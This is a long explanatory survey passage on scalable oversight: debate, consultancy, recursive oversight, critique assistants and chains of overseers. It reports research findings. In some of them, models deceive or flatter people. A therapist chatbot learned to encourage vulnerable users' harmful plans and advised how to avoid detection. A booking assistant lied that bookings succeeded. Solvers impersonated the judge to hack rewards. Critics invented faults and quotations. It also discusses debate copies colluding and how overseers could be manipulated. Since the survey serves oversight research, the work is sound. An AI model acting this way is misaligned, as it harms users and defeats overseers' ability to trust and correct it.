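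A model can fool people even if it was never trained on approval from them or people like them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants accepted more of a model's answers as correct when they could read its reasoning or an explanation written afterward. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was very high when the explanation only supported the answer, and lowest when it gave points for and against. Because this weakness is so common, showing judges different information may help more than choosing different judges.

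### Learning which users to exploit

The models described so far treated everyone alike. Williams and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to exploit only susceptible people. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a chatbot therapist for simulated users with problems such as gambling, smoking or anger. Each user had a profile with a name, occupation, history and character traits. Most users were independent-minded, but a minority trusted the therapist too readily and rated it highly when it encouraged what they wanted to do.

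A second language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on those labels. The chatbot learned to encourage vulnerable users' harmful plans while giving everyone else sound advice, even when vulnerable users were only 2% of the population and nobody had told it to look for them. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed.

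A held-out judge could easily miss this. If she asks her own questions and does not seem vulnerable, she gets the chatbot's good behavior. With 2% of users vulnerable, a hundred random conversations would include only about two with vulnerable users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem at that rate, and the chatbot scored about the same as before training. To catch the problem, the judge would have to seek out vulnerable users, or at least examine the conversations that earned unusually high ratings.

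In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini acted as a separate judge during training, reading the conversations and removing harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced harmful behavior, but in one setting it changed the kind of harm. A booking assistant whose reservation tool kept failing had learned to tell users, who could not see the error, that their booking had gone through. With the judge in place, it stopped lying and instead talked users out of the trip. The judge filtered out the lies but not this persuasion, so training rewarded the persuasion.

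The researchers found that similar harmful behavior emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but the users were always simulated. Simulated users are a weak substitute for real people in an experiment on targeting, which depends on differences between individuals. In *PRISM-X*, language models playing the participants reproduced the overall ranking of the chatbots but predicted individual choices poorly, and they differed from one another much less than the real people did. A targeting experiment with real people would be hard to run, since it would mean deliberately training a chatbot to harm some of them.

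More recent models can target vulnerable people without any such training if someone gives them a motive. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, advise a company's customers. In some conversations, the company secretly instructed the model to promote the option it would not normally recommend. One airline customer had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher, and mentioned that money was extremely tight. When told to promote the voucher, the model cited her tight finances as a reason to take it.

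Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles in this way. Across the nine open models, an open instruction to promote an option increased such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it was not an issue. The difference between anxious and calm customers was 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew a lot. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the company's option.

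This study shows that many current models can recognize a weakness from a single sentence and use it. It does not replicate the therapist experiment, because the models followed an instruction and did not learn from ratings. It also shows that such exploitation is hard for an outside judge to spot. Jiang and colleagues asked language models without special training to identify exploitative replies, and the best setup averaged only 62% accuracy. Detectors trained for the purpose reached 79% but did worse on kinds of vulnerability their training had not covered.

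### Cues that give raters away

A model can target a rater only if something in its input identifies her. Williams and colleagues therefore consider paid annotators harder to target than users, except in pipelines like Anthropic's early one, where the annotators talked to the model themselves.

The cue that distinguishes vulnerable users can be quite arbitrary. In further experiments, half the simulated users were vulnerable and would reward harmful behavior, and the researchers varied how these users differed from the rest. When the only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target vulnerable users faster than when their profiles described them as gullible. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages and only their later replies differed. The chatbot then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable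 users and 20% of those with the rest, so about four in five of its harmful conversations were with vulnerable users.

| Cue | Evidence that a model can use it | How to break the link to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | BERT recognized prolific writers from their text | Have someone else write the prompt |
| A stored profile | A favorite color was enough to identify vulnerable users | Keep the profile from the model during training |
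| Replies during a conversation | The chatbot told users apart after identical openings | Have an outsider rate the conversation |
| A rater's ID | *PRISM-X* fitted a model to each rater through her own code | Train on pooled ratings without IDs |

Removing names and demographic details therefore isn't enough if a harmless detail still predicts how someone will rate. The way developers assign work can also reveal who the raters are. In Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, a prompt's language indicated which vendor's raters would compare the answers. Assigning prompts to labelers at random, as far as their skills allow, would make such cues less informative.

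Developers should record who gave each rating so that they can leave some raters out of training and test the model on them. Outside researchers often can't run this test. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many public preference datasets, including HelpSteer2, do not identify their annotators even by number. The study had to use each rating's position in the data as a stand-in for the person who gave it. A pseudonymous ID that researchers can see but the model can't would allow held-out tests without giving the model another cue to the rater's identity.

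## Debate experiments, where advocates and judge are separate

The evaluators who accepted wrong answers about long stories had the full text, but they lacked time and had no one with an incentive to show them where an argument failed. Debate adds an opponent with that incentive. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge, with each rewarded only for beating the other.

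### How a debate works

Both debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss.

In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

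The judge follows this one line of dispute and never has to compare every destination. The same idea works for questions that nobody could check directly. If Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, she must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. After about 30 halvings they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. In complexity theory terms, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. The same judge can settle only problems in NP by checking one adviser's answer, and most researchers believe NP is a much smaller class.

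Debate separates the advocates, which are the models in training, from the person who decides between them. If developers train on that person's verdicts, the person is acting as a labeler, and the developers still need a held-out judge for the finished model. Debate also gives the opposing advocate a reason to look for errors, which role separation alone does not provide. A separate labeler could discover that an answer's citations are invented, but she gains nothing by looking, whereas the opposing advocate may win the debate by exposing one false citation. The person deciding then has to check the citation the advocate names, which is easier than finding the false one among twenty.

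Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treated this as an open empirical question and tested it only in a small game. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued over which digit it was, taking turns to reveal six pixels to a judge program. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When an honest program and a lying one chose the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false answer in advance.

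### One adviser or two opponents

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for a randomly assigned answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

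Michael and colleagues had human debaters, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, argue over hard questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. The judges could not read the story and saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. A judge's score rose with the probability they gave the correct answer and fell slightly with each extra round.

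Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had not made good use of the evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument.

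The same 19 people served as both debaters and judges, but never as both in the same debate, and they did not learn who the others were until it was over. This kept the roles separate within each debate without requiring separate pools of people. Lying as debaters may even have helped some of them as judges.

GPT-4 was a poor debater in this experiment. It repeated quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent, and as a consultant it lied so badly that judges did better when it lied than when it was honest. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better arguments from GPT-4-Turbo by having it write 16 versions of each one and keeping the version that a second model rated most persuasive. Their judges could not see the story either.

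| Who argued | Who judged | Judge without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | About 50%, by guessing | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | About 50%, by guessing | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | A language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. The improvement in debate also held for judge models whose preferences were not used to select the arguments. Selecting arguments for a judge's approval usually leads models to exploit the judge's errors, but here it made judges more accurate when both sides did it. However, choosing the best of 16 drafts applies much weaker pressure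 than training does.

Both experiments relied on a tool that verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a debater could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out. The opponent can say that a quotation is false, but the judge needs confirmation from a source that neither debater controls.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

When a labeler lacks a document, they can often just read it, which easily solves the problem without debate. It is harder to help a judge who sees everything and still can't tell whether an answer is right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both cases, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and mostly weaker models as judges. Its nine tasks included three where the judge couldn't see the article under debate, and others in mathematics, logic and science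 where the judge saw the same material as the debaters.

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Compared with a judge who answered alone, it clearly helped only on tasks with an article hidden from the judge, and even there it did not beat giving the judge the article. On the other tasks it had little or no advantage. The early successes were therefore due in good part to debaters showing the judge hidden evidence, which is the remedy one would expect from Lang and colleagues' model of a rater who sees only part of the record.

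Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because the adviser must defend a wrong answer half the time. In a second comparison, the model chose which answer to defend. A lone adviser convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices and slightly more of the right ones.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did not assign the models positions to defend. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker judge saw everything. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weighs right and wrong answers equally. Most of the gain came from the judge approving fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

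In the other two pairings, the critic did not help. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solution less often after hearing from the critic, treating the critic's opinion as evidence. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But human pipelines may have the same problem, since a labeler who knows that someone else has already looked for errors may stop looking.

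*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft, before judges without special knowledge. About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%.

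This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The debate group started below chance, so it would be expected to improve somewhat even if people had just guessed again. The 507 participants were split among five conditions, and the final difference of about 9 points between debate and consultancy could be due to chance in groups of that size. Results were mixed when language models judged. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that drop may also be due to chance.

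### Debate used in training

Most of these experiments did not train models on the judge's verdicts, although debate is meant to be a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition mathematics problems, and a smaller, fixed Gemini model judged its solutions. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that attacked each solution. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. When the judge supplied the reward, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained a model rewarded directly for correct answers.

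Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. By 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained such comments. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found untrained model judges of mathematics easy to exploit, but the answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions with no special tricks.

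With a critic, the judge remained able to tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The two-point gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining, which is valuable for developers who lack the correct answers and so can't tell when to stop.

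The critic also soon learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favored length. The researchers had to penalize critiques that exceeded a fixed limit of 50 to 150 words, but such a limit also prevents a critic from properly explaining a subtle error. They told the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for getting solutions rejected, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and the judge believed them. Allowing the solver to reply recovered most of the lost accuracy.

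An opponent who is rewarded for exposing real faults is also rewarded for inventing them, so whether debate helps depends on how well the judge can tell the two apart. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which solutions improved but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. They note that the model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting how long it could reason.

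The critic also had to keep learning. Debate training against a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic, much as Li and colleagues' untrained monitors failed to stop agents from cheating. Human reviewers who never hear about a model's newest tricks resemble the fixed critic. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) had earlier trained debaters on QuALITY's reading questions and found that judges became more accurate. But so far the evidence that debate training reduces exploitation of the judge comes from mathematics problems judged by a model, and subjects without a clear right answer may be much harder.

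### Arguments too large to check

A debater can also win by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The number is actually the product of two large primes, so exactly one of her 1,000 claims is false.

Bob knows that Alice is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. But the rules require him to name the false claim, and to do that he must find a factor, which is far harder. If he guesses, he picks a true claim 99.9% of the time and loses. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. This is the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) takes the prime-number example from work by Barnes (2020).

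Bob might persuade the judge to accept the fast test instead, but there may be no such test for a long argument about economics or a large program. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an earlier and more hopeful theoretical paper, describes debates in which the side with the correct answer has the advantage even if it can use only quick strategies. Obfuscation is a threat when finding a flaw takes far more work than creating it.

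In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob gives each of Alice's claims a probability of being true, so he no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, Bob can give every range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor and still maintain that the number is not prime. Alice gains only if she can pick out claims that he has misjudged, which she can't do if she is no better than he is at telling the ranges apart.

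The guarantee requires stable arguments, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of individual claims must not change the conclusion. Alice's argument is unstable because a 0.1% doubt about each range would overturn it. This requirement also constrains honest debaters. Even if the number were prime, Alice could not win by listing ranges and would need a more stable proof. The protocol also requires an estimator with roughly as much computing power as the prover, and a judge who answers the small questions at the end correctly. Because the guarantee is a mathematical result about ideal players, it provides little evidence about whether human judges would answer those questions correctly.

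### Why opponents have little reason to make a deal

If Bob notices Alice's lie, he loses the debate by keeping quiet but may win by exposing it. They could agree to take turns winning, but each would then win half the time, no more than two equal debaters would expect from a fair contest, and either could do better by breaking the agreement. Irving and colleagues contrast this with rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest, which would let both earn rewards by telling consistent lies.

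This argument covers only the points that the judge awards. Irving and colleagues mention a debater that tampers with the software so that both sides win every time. A goal outside the game could have a similar effect. Developers usually have one model play both sides, which keeps the opponents equally strong. But if that model had somehow acquired the goal of getting a certain piece of code approved, both copies would share that goal, and the copy assigned to argue against the code might lose deliberately.

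There is only indirect evidence on how likely this is. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues instructed both players to mislead a weakened judge. During training, the solver soon learned to ignore the instruction because correct solutions won more often, but the critic kept inventing faults. The researchers call this a mild test, since an instruction is easier to overcome than a goal the model has learned. Outside debate, *More than Independent* (2026) found that copies of some models shared answers despite a rule against it, while copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

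Two copies of a model can miss the same error without any agreement between them. If Alice relies on a false theorem that Bob also believes, he has no reason to question it. Making him argue the other side ensures that he objects to something, but he may object to the wrong step. A model from a different developer or a human specialist would be a more useful critic here than a second copy, if they knew enough to see the flaw.

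### Biases that either side can use

Even a perfect opponent has to convince a judge who may be biased. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating early information to anchor the judge, committing logical fallacies, using jargon, or writing more. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

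The result shows that judges are vulnerable, but it doesn't fairly test whether an opponent protects them. The researchers created each manipulated debate by rewriting one side's speeches and leaving the other side's unchanged, so the opponent was still answering the original version and could not object to the trick. They also kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six language models. Afterward, only 30% of judges could say which side had used a trick. Of those judges, 48% had sided with that side, compared with 63% of the others. An opponent who pointed out the trick might therefore have helped.

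Truth may also have less of an advantage than debate requires. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true claims and false ones. People who were unsure to begin with, as debate judges usually are, found both equally persuasive. Lies did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. In one experiment, truth gave models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders.

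When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a mistaken belief about a subject, reading a debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%, as if it had taken from the debate whatever fit the belief. Their human judges did better in groups. Majority votes by people who had read the debate separately were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before reading it, but discussing the case afterward did not improve accuracy. Requiring copies of Claude to reach consensus reduced accuracy, because judges in the minority gave in even when they were right.

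If two debaters both learn to use a bias that most judges share, the effects cancel out only if the bias helps both equally. A bias based on speaking order favors one debater, but developers can correct for it by running each debate in both orders. Even a correct verdict doesn't cover everything a judge takes away from a debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically that a debater can slant its statements slightly, in a consistent direction, and still win. Each slant is too small for the opponent to challenge successfully, but over many rounds the slants can convey a good deal about a question the judge wasn't asked to decide. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge the pattern across several rounds, which limits this kind of slant but gives the judge more to check.

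## Recursive oversight, where each person judges only a fragment

Recursive oversight tries to cover an entire question, whereas a debate judge follows a single line of dispute and relies on the opponents to choose one that matters. The method divides a judgment into pieces small enough for a person to check, gives them to different people or to models trained earlier, and combines the answers. Someone who checks one piece may never learn the overall question, which makes this an extreme form of blinding.

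### Dividing a hard judgment

Few people could quickly grade a research report on ways to limit climate change. But the task can be split into smaller ones, as Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. One is to list the most promising measures, and an even smaller one is to estimate how much reducing food waste would help. People can answer or grade the smallest questions, and models trained on their answers and grades can then help people with the next larger ones.

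Two proposals from 2018 build on this idea. In *iterated amplification*, a person answers a question with help from several copies of a model, each handling a subquestion. Developers train a new model to answer as the whole team would, give the person copies of it, and repeat. In *recursive reward modeling*, models help people evaluate other models' work. Developers might first train a model to point out mistakes, since confirming a mistake is easier than finding one. That model then helps people grade harder work, and their grades become the reward for the next model.

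Both proposals assume that people or models can do the pieces of a hard task without knowing the whole, an idea called *factored cognition*.

### Why an overseer might read only a few words

Paul Christiano wants to keep each person's piece small for security. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines many copies of himself working together. One copy might turn against the group by chance, perhaps on one day in a million, but a large group would rarely contain more than one such copy at a time. A clever argument for sabotage is more dangerous because it might work on every copy that reads it. Adding raters therefore protects against accidents but not against manipulation, which requires limiting what each rater reads.

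Christiano defines an attack as any message that turns a person against the group. He hopes that even the simplest attack is more complex than the questions that nobody can break down further. If so, the group can divide any input into pieces too simple to contain an attack. Nobody has to read the whole input to divide it, because a person can pass part of it along unread. An attack on the group would have to be more complex than an attack on one person, and a group of such groups should be even harder to attack.

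This requires a measure of complexity. Christiano imagines a procedure that generates questions at random and lets μ(Q) be the probability that it produces question Q. The complexity of Q, in bits, is

$$k(Q) = -\log_2 \mu(Q)$$

Half the time, the procedure generates some other question and picks one of the N subquestions that come up in answering it. A subquestion Q′ that comes up under many different questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on is therefore fairly likely:

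$$\mu(Q') > \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

Someone may ask when an event happened to decide either whether it caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than the question it came from as long as no single question contributes more than 1/32 of the sum. The subquestion must therefore lose about 5 bits of information about which question it came from. Christiano expects someone to find a better definition of complexity.

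He also considers how developers could check that simple questions are safe. A person who generates one every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. He expects people who deliberately look for attacks to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so the ten could cover the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions. Christiano would feel fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions to contain no attack and quite unsafe relying on 10³⁰. He doesn't know where attacks would start to appear between those two numbers.

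These numbers are one researcher's guesses about a careful and well-informed overseer. They count random samples, but they also suggest how much an overseer could safely read. Suppose she may respond only to messages on a fixed list, and the list has 10⁸ or 10³⁰ entries:

| Possible messages | Information | Words from a 10,000-word vocabulary | Pixels in 16 shades of gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | About 27 bits | 2 | 6 |
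| 10³⁰ | About 100 bits | 7 | 24 |

The word counts assume a 10,000-word vocabulary, which allows 10,000² = 10⁸ combinations of two words and 10²⁸ of seven. Most combinations are nonsense, so a list of common questions could include longer ones, but the overseer would still read far less than any ordinary labeler does. Developers could not make up for a longer list by testing more. Even if the ten people found attacks 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, they would need about 5 × 10²⁰ years to cover 10³⁰ questions.

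### Knowledge that does not come in pieces

A translator who reads a whole French sentence uses knowledge that she can't put into words, and much of it is useless if she sees only two words at a time. Christiano credits this example to Wei Dai, an early critic of the scheme, but would "go on breaking tasks down anyway". A group working on such fragments would translate worse, and might eventually know no French and have to consult a dictionary. Christiano thinks this could be acceptable if the group learned to use outside sources, including human experts, though he admits that relying on them brings back some of the risk.

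Dai argues in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that the same problem affects helpfulness. To help a user, a person has to notice when a request is ambiguous, guess what the user would object to and weigh that against the request. People can't fully explain how they do this either, so an overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally. Dai doubts that outside experts would solve the problem. Experts who saw large pieces of a task could be manipulated too, while those who saw only small pieces could not use what they know.

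The replies to Dai distinguish incompetence from resistance to human control. If a user asks an AI to make her some money and it hacks into her bank without realizing that she would object, that is incompetence, according to one reply. The AI would be resisting control if it hid the hack so that she could not correct it. The hope is that oversight split into small pieces can reliably prevent this resistance, and that competence will improve as the group grows. Christiano called Dai's objection "reasonable but not decisive".

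This distinction is less reassuring for a feedback pipeline. If labelers misread a request because they see only part of it, their ratings train the model to repeat the misreading, even if nobody has manipulated them.

### What people missed when they saw only a part

From September to November 2018, 103 programmers tried to solve mathematical programming problems in relay. Each person worked for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone new. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving math problems by relay* that the group started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. Many of the relays were short, and the researchers didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone.

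One participant recalled spending all ten minutes reading earlier notes. The work went best when someone had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem for almost seven hours without fixing a one-line mistake in the code. These participants could see the whole problem and all the earlier work, but had too little time to take it in.

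Ought, a research organization that had contributed to the relay project, later switched from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of experts' work, according to its (2019) progress update. Its judges could read only 650 characters.

In an experiment published by Ought (2020), an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Several judges evaluated each step, and an argument passed only if every step did.

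| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations, in one step | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, in about four steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The divided evaluation rejected nearly every false claim but also more than half of the true ones. This is a natural result of requiring every step to pass. If each of four sound steps has an independent 80% chance of passing, the whole argument passes only 41% of the time.

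The accuracy figures are also optimistic because Ought chose the passing thresholds after seeing the results. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. When a step passed only if its median rating was above 75%, accuracy on the four-step arguments fell to 55%. Ought could not tell whether four steps were better than one.

Some of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers but meant immature adults. The evidence for this was scattered through the review, so the second expert could not refute the claim with one short quotation.

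In another case, the subclaims showed that a reviewer cared about a film's politics and was glad it had spread despite a ban in China. The main claim was that he was glad its political statement had spread, but he was pleased about its artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert couldn't explain it because the rules allowed only quotations.

OpenAI's book project went further and trained a model on judgments of parts of a book. Wu and colleagues split each book, usually a novel of more than 100,000 words, into about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarized the passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. Labelers wrote example summaries for individual steps and compared the model's attempts, which they could do without having read the book. Collecting examples from people who had read whole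 books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

The researchers then chose 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had not seen in training, and had two people read each one, write their own summary and rate the model's. On a seven-point scale, the best model earned a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Its average rating was well below the human summaries' average, and many of its summaries read like lists of events. The method's design also makes it handle some stories badly, such as a mystery in which an early detail becomes important only at the end, or one in which resentment grows too slowly to be obvious in any single chapter.

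The project did not separate roles, and the same labelers both wrote examples and compared summaries. They often worked on a book's opening passages consecutively, so they saw more context than the model did.

### Assistants that point out flaws

Developers can give a labeler a model that points out what to check, instead of giving her less to read. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to criticize summaries that each covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the others, trying to make some good and deliberately hiding a flaw in the rest. Six labelers worked on each text, two for each kind of summary. One of the two worked without critiques, and the other saw eight written by the model.

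With the critiques, labelers found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found the deliberately hidden flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. Labelers found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

The people who had hidden the flaws also checked whether the labelers' criticisms of their summaries were valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms from labelers who had the model's help and 73% of those from labelers who didn't, so the help did not make labelers noticeably less accurate. But labelers with help made more criticisms, and therefore more invalid ones, about 0.4 per summary instead of 0.2. When labelers used one of the model's critiques, they left the wording unchanged about 85% of the time.

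This shows that assistance can help labelers find flaws, which is only part of their job. Saunders and colleagues first tried to help labelers choose between two answers, as in RLHF, but found that task harder to work with. The critic had also learned from the same pool of labelers it was helping. It could point out flaws that their colleagues would have noticed, but its training did little to help it find flaws that the whole pool overlooked.

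The model also seemed to leave some flaws unmentioned. The researchers compared two ways of picking the best of several answers: using the model's predictions of which was least likely to contain flaws, and using people's ratings of how serious the flaws described in its critiques were. The model's predictions led to better answers, and the researchers found no clear sign that larger models closed the gap. A model may be better at recognizing a bad answer than at explaining what is wrong with it. But a labeler who relies on the critiques will not learn about the flaws they leave out.

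### How errors and manipulation spread upward

The book project shows how an error can survive even when labelers at higher levels work carefully. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model received only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Labelers at the next level were told to judge a summary only against the text the model had received, which was now the earlier summary. A labeler who followed these instructions would therefore have rewarded the model for repeating the mistake.

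Errors like this accumulated, and ratings for whole books were well below those for any single step. Wu and colleagues also had trouble training the model on the higher-level steps. A model trained only on the opening part of each book's tree of summaries did about as well as one trained on the full tree.

Even rare errors add up when a book is split into many pieces. A typical book required more than 220 summaries. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, about 20% of books would have at least one. Assigning several people to each piece would not have prevented the error about the marriage proposal, because they would all have read the same short passage.

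Wu and colleagues considered letting labelers consult the original text when the summaries seemed confusing, but decided against it, mainly because their models could read only short inputs and also because it would have made the labelers' work harder. Giving labelers this access also conflicts with Christiano's security argument, because someone who can look up the context can also come across a manipulative passage. One compromise is to keep a record of every step, so that a reviewer can trace a statement back to the passage it came from, though this helps only if the statement looks suspicious.

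Manipulation can spread in a similar way. A person who has fallen for a persuasive argument may repeat it in her answer, which then becomes someone else's input. Christiano's scheme would limit the length of these answers too. A two-word limit would make it very hard for her to pass on the argument, but she could still pass on a wrong one-word verdict.

A group can also go wrong when nobody in it has made a mistake or fallen for an attack. Suppose one person writes down her best guess at what a user values, and another works out which action would best serve those values. The result treats a guess as certain, and an AI that acted on the result might even resist the user's attempts to correct it. Christiano regards preventing this as an open problem. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects more broadly that he sees no concrete version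 of the scheme in which all the parts work at once.

### Chains of overseers

If people can't oversee a very capable model directly, they might oversee a weaker one, which then oversees a stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They treated each step as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to evade oversight, and rated both with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If their ratings for the game are G and H, the overseer's chance of winning is

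$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Every step in the chain must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding a step narrows the rating gap at each step but creates another opportunity to fail.

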